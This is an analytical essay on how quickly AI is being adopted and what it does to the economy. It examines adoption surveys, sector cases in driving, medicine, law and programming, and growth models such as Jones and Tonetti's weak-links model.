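The direction of the short-run effect is more believable than the size of the corrected estimate, since a fall of 60 points would cripple most factories. Some of the loss was real, not just investment that statisticians failed to count. Among older plants, about a third of the loss came from abandoning established ways of managing production. The later gains are overstated because the comparison leaves out firms that failed. These factories also used industrial AI from before ChatGPT, built into production lines. A chatbot that an employee can open in a browser may require less reorganization, and may also bring smaller gains.

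### The dispute over speed

Narayanan and Kapoor think most claims of rapid adoption confuse deployment with diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that one has to know how many people use a capability, for how long and for what, as well as how many have access to it. Their best example was how few ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model before GPT-5 began choosing for them. But many people ask a chatbot for recipes or polite emails, which don't require much reasoning, so some of them may have understood the options and had no use for a slower model.

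Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize a popular chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Netflix and others. They consider the comparison unfair because a social network is of little use until one's friends join, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, when curious people have signed up but nobody has had time to change how they work. A year later, they write, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users.

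The 100 million figure is doubtful. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, traces it to SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic. He finds another report more reliable, which cites two people with knowledge of the numbers and puts ChatGPT at more than 30 million users after two months. The growth was also not a record. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* concludes that the game Pokémon GO grew faster, though it still regards ChatGPT as an outlier.

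The chart is poor evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to it is now dated. Doubling from 100 to 200 million users in a year is slow only compared with the first two months. Tracking one product can also mislead. Between August and November 2025, ChatGPT's monthly users grew by 5% while Google Gemini's grew by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. ChatGPT's slowdown was partly due to people switching to other products.

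Revenue is a better argument that AI is spreading unusually fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reported in 2025 that the major AI companies' combined annualised revenue had grown more than tenfold in two years, to billions of dollars. This partly answers the complaint about deployment, because people rarely keep paying for something they never use. But revenue can multiply while the number of users hardly changes, if a few customers, such as software companies, give AI much longer jobs. Revenue also measures what customers spend rather than what they gain, and McKinsey's figures suggest that many companies have not yet seen a gain.

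Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, calls AI adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians published in November 2026. Drawing on decades of sociology, he describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people then learn. Hype encourages people to experiment. A few early adopters show what a tool can do, others try it, and most wait until its usefulness is obvious and well understood. In the end, people trust their own experience more than the hype. Vinsel also tells his audience that AI plainly helps with historical research.

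The survey evidence fits Vinsel's description fairly well. Use varies widely among people in the same job, using AI for one task seems to lead people to use it for others, and Gallup finds that employees whose managers actively support AI are nearly twice as likely to use it frequently. But Vinsel describes how people adopt a technology and gives no figures for how long they take. A normal adoption process can still be fast. Iowa farmers also learned about hybrid corn from their neighbours, and in some places nearly all of them had switched within a few years.

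### How far the early figures can be extended

Fitting a logistic curve to each of the survey's measures makes it possible to compare their speeds of diffusion. If every working-age adult will eventually use generative AI, the rise from 44.6 to 61.8% in seven quarters corresponds to a growth parameter of about 0.40 a year, or 11 years to go from 10 to 90%. If AI will eventually assist every hour of work, the rise from 4.1 to 6.3% gives a parameter of about 0.26, or 17 years. Most earlier innovations took 15 to 30 years, so AI's diffusion is faster than usual when measured by the share of adults who use it, but within the usual range when measured by the share of work hours it assists.

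The share of hours is more relevant to the economy but harder to project. The table shows when AI would assist half of all work hours under three assumptions, using the same two starting figures for each.

| Assumption about growth from 2026 | Half of all work hours |
|---|---|
| The same number of percentage points each year | About 2061 |
| A logistic curve that ends at 100% of hours | Late 2036 |
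| The same percentage growth each year | Late 2034 |

In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the present as the first half-decade of a 50-year diffusion. He could accept the same data as someone who expects most office work to change within ten years. Two years of figures can't show which of them is right, particularly because nobody knows where adoption will level off.

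The models are also changing during the surveys. The share of assisted hours suits AI that people use as a tool, but it would miss much of the spread of AI that works alone. In 2024, an "assisted hour" usually meant that someone was typing questions into a chatbot. If a company gives a whole job to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, no employee spends an hour on it, and the measured share may not rise at all.

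## Studies of single sectors: driving, medicine, law and programming

Economy-wide averages combine workplaces where AI works badly with workplaces where it works well but something else delays its use. Studies of single sectors can sometimes distinguish between the two. One test is to imagine that the technology became fully reliable tomorrow. Delays that would then end are technical, while those that would continue because of rules, habits or the way people organise their work are institutional.

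### Driving

Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. This timeline comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

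Technical problems seem to account for most of the eleven years before the first public service. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that safety limits how much larger each round of learning on real roads can be than the last. Even if regulators had waived every rule in 2012, the cars would presumably still not have been fit to drive alone.

Waymo grew quickly once its cars worked. Between 2021 and 2024, they covered about 50 million driverless miles, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same places, or about 4,400 for each of Waymo's. Waymo says its total had reached 271.3 million by June 2026, so roughly four-fifths of its driverless miles came in the previous eighteen months.

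Waymo uses these miles to compare its cars with human drivers in the same cities. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for people:

reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82%.

The human figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without it, the figure would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. There were about 3, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

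IIHS independently checked Waymo's safety record using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports, as well as scrapes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report takes some judgement, but the two studies found very similar results for injury crashes.

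Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't show how safe the cars are there. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, after cars had driven into construction zones, the state restricted the service and Waymo paused it nationwide, then began restoring it gradually in late July. On 5 November 2026, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no injuries or collisions.

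A regulator enforced the delay to Waymo's freeway service in California, but the cause was technical. The cars had failed at a specific task, and failed again after Waymo tried to fix the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. Before the pause it had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The ban is therefore a poor example of people protecting the status quo, although one day before it Kapoor and colleagues had cited resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of this.

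Public expectations could create a more clearly institutional delay. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. On city streets, Waymo's cars have between five and six times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If the public insists on ten times fewer, expansion would be delayed even though the cars would already save lives. That delay could reasonably be called either a technical shortfall or an institutional barrier. Reimer also cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software, which means many of the recorded miles were driven with older versions.

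### Hospital alarms and breast scans

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites past research on admitted patients, which found that the model caught only 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Narayanan and Kapoor say one reason is that the model treated a prescription for antibiotics as a warning sign, although doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. As a result, the model looked accurate on old records but gave doctors little help when they needed a warning.

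Narayanan and Kapoor use the failure of Epic's sepsis model to argue that safety slows the spread of AI in high-stakes work. Yet the model spread quickly. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the difficulty of finding errors in complex models, but Epic's first model was a form of logistic regression, one of the simple, decades-old methods that they contrast with modern machine learning.

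Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it outperformed the original at all of them. It still produces many false alarms, largely because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, the model would flag about 25 of those 41 patients and about 163 of the other 959, so almost seven in eight flagged patients would not have sepsis. False alerts are even more common when every repeated prediction is counted separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found roughly 24 for each true alert on that basis.

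Hospitals adopted the old version quickly, although it was a weak tool, and were slow to replace it. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a similar history in breast screening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists extra for using it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Here an institution sped up the spread of a technology that did not work well.

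### Radiologists and their numbers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States now has about 10% more radiologists and a shortage of them, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis.

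These numbers refute a forecast about jobs, but they are weak evidence about how far AI has spread. Employment can rise even if AI reads every scan, because faster scans lead doctors to order more of them. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. In the United States, scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals made the same change.

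The same could happen with AI. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. If AI halved interpretation time, patients who now take 100 hours of work would take 82. If the number of patients then grew by 25%, as American radiologists' caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, and the other work grew in proportion, the total would rise to 102.5 hours.

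By one estimate, 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or deploying it in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Narayanan and Mousa explain radiology's resistance differently. In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan observes that the profession's expected growth doesn't seem to depend on any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Mousa agrees that the job is broader than reading scans, but she also describes many technical faults in the models. Most look for one condition in one type of image, and their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. A radiologist told her of a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Because Mousa names specific failures,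 her account is more convincing for the models hospitals had up to 2025, and much of the delay was therefore technical.

Some barriers would remain even if the models worked perfectly. Medicare pays for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. A company that retrains an approved model has to seek approval again, so the products on sale lag behind the best available technology.

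But these barriers can be overcome. The FDA has cleared IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, to work without a doctor. Its maker made the system reliable within narrow limits. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it has to reject blurred or badly lit images. The company also took on the liability that hospitals and their insurers didn't want, agreeing to pay damages if the system misclassifies an image while a clinic is using it as the FDA prescribes.

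### Doctors' habits and drug trials

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but this included harmless uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The survey usefully separates routine uses from riskier ones, but it does not show why so few doctors wanted a chatbot's opinion. They may have feared a lawsuit, or correctly judged that the chatbots of 2024 made too many mistakes. The figures are also two years old, and the technology has improved a lot since then.

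The bottleneck in drug development is clinical trials, which Kapoor and colleagues say take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. Some of the delay is also biological, because a trial that measures five-year survival has to last at least five years, however efficient the regulator.

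Kapoor and colleagues do not estimate how much of the time goes to approvals, recruiting patients or waiting for results, so their example can't show how much time reform would save. AI could also help without shortening any trial. If it chose better drug candidates, fewer trials would fail, and the same number of trials would produce more useful drugs.

### Law

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor give this little weight because the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised information, which language models do well, and tests less of what lawyers do for clients. They developed a more detailed argument with Justin Curl, then a law student at Harvard, in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which examines what would hold back better legal services even if AI became much more capable.

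One obstacle is licensing. American states forbid people without a licence to apply the law to someone else's circumstances, and doing so is a felony in some states. The rules cover even simple help. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, although responding is often easy and many of the claims have no merit. New York created a tick-box form, but defendants must decide, for example, whether to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a court to protect them from prosecution. A federal judge granted the protection, but an appeals court later removed it.

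An AI tool could explain the form too, but its developer would face the same legal risk. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits accusing it of practicing law without a license, including cases in 2011, 2015, 2017 and 2024. It changed its business model to settle the 2011 case. The delay is clearly institutional because the task is simple. The size of the delay is uncertain, since LegalZoom kept selling its services and anyone can now ask a general chatbot what "laches" means.

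Arizona and Utah provide the best evidence that the rules matter. Both relaxed their restrictions on who may own a law firm, and Utah also let businesses seek exemptions from the licensing rules. Arizona kept its reforms, and its number of authorised businesses rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah later tightened its eligibility requirements, and its number fell from 39 to 11. Businesses in both states had access to the same technology, so a difference in AI can't explain why the numbers moved in opposite directions. But these figures count legal businesses of all kinds, so they don't show how many used AI or whether clients paid less.

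A different problem is that competition between opposing lawyers can use up the savings from AI. Suppose each side in a lawsuit files ten motions at $10,000 each, for a total of $200,000. AI halves the cost of a motion, and each side responds by filing twenty. The clients still pay $200,000 in total, neither side has gained an advantage, and the judge has to read 40 motions instead of 20.

Curl and colleagues think something like this happened when documents became digital. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other. Computers made records easier to search, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by demanding or handing over too many. Among the 200 largest American companies, average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the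 evidence is too limited to show what digitisation caused; costs might have risen even more without it.

This competition limits the benefits of AI, but it doesn't necessarily slow adoption. Two rival firms might both adopt AI within a year because each fears losing to the other. A survey would show very fast diffusion, even though clients saw no improvement. The argument also doesn't cover all legal work. A couple writing a will have no opponent, and small firms could save money by using AI for billing and scheduling. In a 2017 study, lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on work they could charge for.

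Judges may become the next bottleneck. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Courts could use AI to keep up, and one early report suggests that it is helping Brazilian courts resolve cases faster. But Curl and colleagues want people to go on deciding cases, and they call this a value judgement. A society that disagreed could remove much of the delay by letting AI settle small disputes.

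### Why programming moved faster

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, although about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Ordinary software teams probably lag behind, because an AI laboratory is unusually keen to use AI and skilled at using it. The share of code that AI writes overstates the labour saved, because programmers still have to decide what to build and review the results. Even so, nothing comparable has happened in radiology or law, where a professional usually remains responsible for each piece of work.

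Automatic checking is probably the main reason programmers have adopted AI quickly, because an AI system can test its own code and use the errors to try again. A radiologist who misses a small tumour, by contrast, may not find out for years. Software developers also need no licence, and they can usually undo a faulty change before it does much harm. That is less true of software that controls aircraft or medical equipment, where adoption is likely to be slower.

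Digital inputs help, but they can't be enough on their own, because radiology has them too, along with clear benchmarks and repetitive tasks. Mousa describes it as a field optimised for replacing people. Her example of fast adoption outside programming is content moderation, where machines make 94% of decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. No automatic test can prove that a post breaks the rules, so low liability and the ability to reverse a mistake may matter as much as automatic checking.

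Some parts of programming may not stay so far ahead. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of software development, such as working out what a client needs, is also open-ended. Programmers can therefore adopt coding tools quickly even if the companies that buy software adapt slowly.

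The success of AI coding tools weakens one reason to expect slow adoption in other sectors. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that developers still have to build products around better models. A system that recommends social media posts, for example, can need around a million lines of code besides its models. If AI can write most of this code, new products for medicine and law also become cheaper to build.

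### Which delays would outlast better technology

The table applies the test from the start of this section to each sector.

| Sector | Delay from technology that did not work well enough | Delay likely to remain if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Over a decade of development, then failures at freeway construction zones | Demands that cars be far safer than people |
| Hospitals and radiology | False alarms, narrow models, poor results at new hospitals | Approval, insurance and the required physician's reading |
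| Drug development | Finding good candidates | Trials on people |
| Law | Unreliable work on tasks that need judgement | Licensing and judges' time |
| Programming | Weakness on open-ended tasks | Review, and changes in how companies buy and use software |

Drug development and law fit the normal-technology view best, because their main obstacles lie outside the AI system. However, the evidence for this is weaker than the arguments. For example, nobody has yet had an excellent AI lawyer and measured how long the rules delayed its use with clients.

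Driverless cars have spread slowly, as the forecast predicts, but not for the reason usually given. Seventeen years after the project began, driverless taxis operate in only a few places, mainly because making them safe was hard. In this respect they resemble the steam engine, which many mill owners rightly ignored until engineers had improved it. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Medical rules do hold back autonomous systems, but hospitals adopted the sepsis model and the mammogram software before anyone had shown that they helped patients.

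Programming is the clearest exception to slow adoption. About four years after the early chatbots, AI was writing most of a leading laboratory's code. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the larger reorganisation has barely begun, which may be true, but they would still have to explain why one stage took so little time.

The factors in the table's two columns also affect each other. The FDA demands more of autonomous systems because one defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. As evidence of reliability accumulates, regulators and insurers have less reason to require a human check. Technical progress can therefore shorten institutional delays, though the dispute over simple legal help shows that it doesn't always do so.

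These sectors are a poor sample of the economy. Three of the four have strict licensing or safety rules, which most workplaces lack. Driving and radiology attract attention partly because experts made confident forecasts about them that failed, and people would write less about a sector where AI spread on schedule. Most of the evidence is American, and much of the medical evidence concerns models that could do only one task. Four cases are enough to show that an obstacle exists, but not how common it is or how long the average delay lasts. They also leave out much of office work, such as planning, purchasing and management, which requires no licence and can't be checked by an automatic test.

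## Economic models that carry the past forward to AI

Economists use growth models to estimate how much such obstacles would hold back the whole economy, and their results differ widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

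Each forecast depends on the model's inputs, many of which come from history. One model uses the rate at which machines have taken over tasks since 1950, and another uses the speed at which people adopted electricity and computers. The forecasts are valid only if those rates also apply to AI.

### Weak links

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat AI as the latest stage in at least a century of automation. The central idea of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the weak link, an essential task that limits output however well the other tasks are done.

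Imagine a job with 100 stages that take an hour each. If a machine makes 30 of them instantaneous, the job takes 70 hours, and a worker can finish about 1.4 times as many jobs as before. Output here is the harmonic mean of the productivities of the tasks:

output = 1 / (average of 1/productivity).

If every task starts with a productivity of 1, a task that becomes infinitely productive contributes zero to the average of 1/productivity. Output is the inverse of that average. When 30% of tasks become infinitely productive, the average falls to 0.7 and output rises to about 1.4 times its starting level. Output reaches 10 times that level at 90% of tasks and 100 times at 99%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

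Jones and Tonetti use a more general formula. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of the economy become infinitely productive, and the amount of all other work stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the harmonic mean. When σ is 1 or above, a single infinitely productive task would make output infinite, so Jones and Tonetti think the true value must be below 1, and they use 0.3.

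| Share of the economy made infinitely productive | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of workers' earnings and a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that third would raise output by only about 19%.

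The 19% figure assumes that people whose work AI takes over add nothing to the rest of the economy. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining accountants as electricians would take a long time, so 19% may be closer to the early effect, but the eventual gain could be larger.

Historical evidence first enters the model through the elasticity, σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies whose average estimate was 0.3, and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These studies measured how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which in the model is an upper limit on σ. Data on computers also suggests that σ is low. Computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily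 have replaced other things that firms need, that share would have grown.

This is good evidence that weak links exist. But it comes from machines that could do only some of the work, so it can't show how many tasks will remain weak links once AI can do most of them.

### Seventy years of automation as an input

Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that each industry had long needed and that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines, and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.

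The two economists call this measurement "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

The automation rate then goes into a version of growth accounting. When machines take over some tasks, the same workers can concentrate on fewer of them. With an elasticity of 0.3, each percentage point of automation raises the measured productivity of labour by 1.43 points. That measure grew by 2.3% a year, so

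growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other causes = 2.3 − 1.43 × 1.7 ≈ −0.1% a year.

Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so improving machines must account for all of it. Because capital received only 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then.

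These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate, the machines' advantage fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to find its margin of error. That would show whether ChatGPT's estimates are consistent, but checking the accuracy of an estimate such as the share of farms that had automated a task in 1957 would require historical records.

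To look ahead, they let automation speed up the production of ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They ran the model with two histories:

- If machines improve as they have in private business as a whole, growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.
- If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people was 9.5 points a year, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

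Infinite income is obviously a mathematical result and not something that could happen, but it marks where the model has growth running away. Whether it does so depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number, Φ. Below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth of the population. Above 1, it explodes. They estimate it roughly as

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3,

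where 0.5% is their guess at how fast people improve at their tasks, and 3% is the economy's initial growth. The computer industry's automation rate of about 4% gives 2. The rate for private business gives almost exactly 1, and their more precise figure is 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, growth would then settle at 19% a year, although the economy would take far longer than a century to get there. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, Φ would be about 0.57 and growth would settle at 1.3%. The very long run of this model is therefore close to useless as a forecast. The next few decades are less sensitive because automation takes so long to build up.

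The results have also changed between versions of the paper, which the two economists label preliminary. In February 2026 they put explosive growth 75 years away, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of their talk. In the March version, growth exploded within about 35 years in the fastest case. By July, growth in the fastest case reached 13% in 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

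### What the model holds fixed

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes the model as having "nothing particularly 'AI'" about it. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey thinks it measures past automation sensibly but will persuade few people who expect fast growth, because its fixed parameters come from the decades before the recent advances in AI.

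He lists several things the model can't represent. In the model, new ideas improve machines on all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies have a strong incentive to aim research at whatever is holding them back. The model has only one stock of ideas, with no separate stock for ideas about AI, so it can't include recursive self-improvement. It also has no digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies invest in them.

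The most serious omission from Jones and Tonetti's model seems to be the incentive to work on bottlenecks. Growth in the model is slow because a few tasks improve slowly, but nobody in it can choose to concentrate on those tasks. Adding digital workers would change the model less than it might seem, because capital can already replace a worker completely on any task where it is cheap enough, and a digital worker is just very productive capital. The real disagreement is over how soon capital will become good at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimate by fitting a curve to data from 1950 to 2023.

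Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and he offers no growth forecast. Adding bottlenecks to a model doesn't guarantee slow growth, though. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the GATE model has bottlenecks equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6, yet its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027. Even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. Epoch AI considers the 2027 figure extremely unlikely and looked for what the model had left out.

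Jones presented the case for weak links to a wider audience in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer of 2026. He points out that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, despite electricity, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones has disclosed a move to Anthropic, but the company would benefit if people expected AI to transform the economy soon, so that interest can't easily explain an article arguing that the transformation will be slow.

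The journal's managing editor summarised the article on his blog under the title *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). That title is firmer than Jones's abstract, which calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

The historical precedent also depends on the period chosen. Growth has been steady over the past 150 years but has accelerated over the past 10,000. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, includes the reply that growth today is much faster than before the Industrial Revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers. No country at the technological frontier grew by 20% a year in either period.

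### Adoption speeds borrowed from electricity and computers

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, base their assumptions about how fast AI will be adopted on the spread of electricity and computers. They estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Estimates of this kind multiply a few numbers together:

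gain in productivity = share of work that AI can help with × share of it where firms adopt AI × gain on that work.

If AI can help with half of all work, firms adopt it for 40% of that work within ten years, and it makes the work 30% more productive, overall productivity rises by 6%, or about 0.6 points a year. If firms adopt it for only 20% of that work, the gain is 3%. An error in the adoption speed taken from past technologies therefore makes the forecast wrong by the same proportion.

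The factory figures show how large that error could be. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power in 1899, but their share rose by about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919. With the other two numbers unchanged, 5 points of adoption would raise productivity by 0.75%, and 28 points would raise it by 4.2%.

The other numbers are just as open to dispute. As Jones and Tonetti report, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points.

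### Forecasts in levels and in scenarios

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5% "a much more reasonable baseline". They say that they are not making a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

They recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy needs to grow by 4.7% a year to double in that time, and by 16.6% to become ten times as large. This is a useful check on casual predictions, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible, which comes from living with growth of about 2%. Someone who believes that AI breaks with the past could accept the arithmetic and still expect the tenfold increase.

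Moll and Imas show that an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth once machines replace labour fast enough. But they argue that this would happen in the real world only if automation spread quickly through the whole economy, people kept spending heavily on what machines produce, someone bought the output, cyber incidents didn't destroy much of the value, and AI automated research. The case for slow growth is therefore mostly a judgement about whether these conditions will hold.

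They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Winning the bet would be weak evidence for their baseline, because they would also win if growth reached 12%.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) work out what would happen to the American economy by 2030 in three scenarios that differ in speed. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The table also includes the shares of tasks that Brown (2026) reports for each scenario in *How AI might reshape the economy*.

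| Scenario | Tasks AI performs | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | About the same impact as the internet |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | A bigger impact than the internet or the railroad |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Unprecedented, with growth of 15% a year |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* includes a substantial scenario in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. The extreme scenario probably requires both recursive self-improvement and fast adoption, according to the paper. This is close to the one exception Narayanan and Kapoor make to their own forecast.

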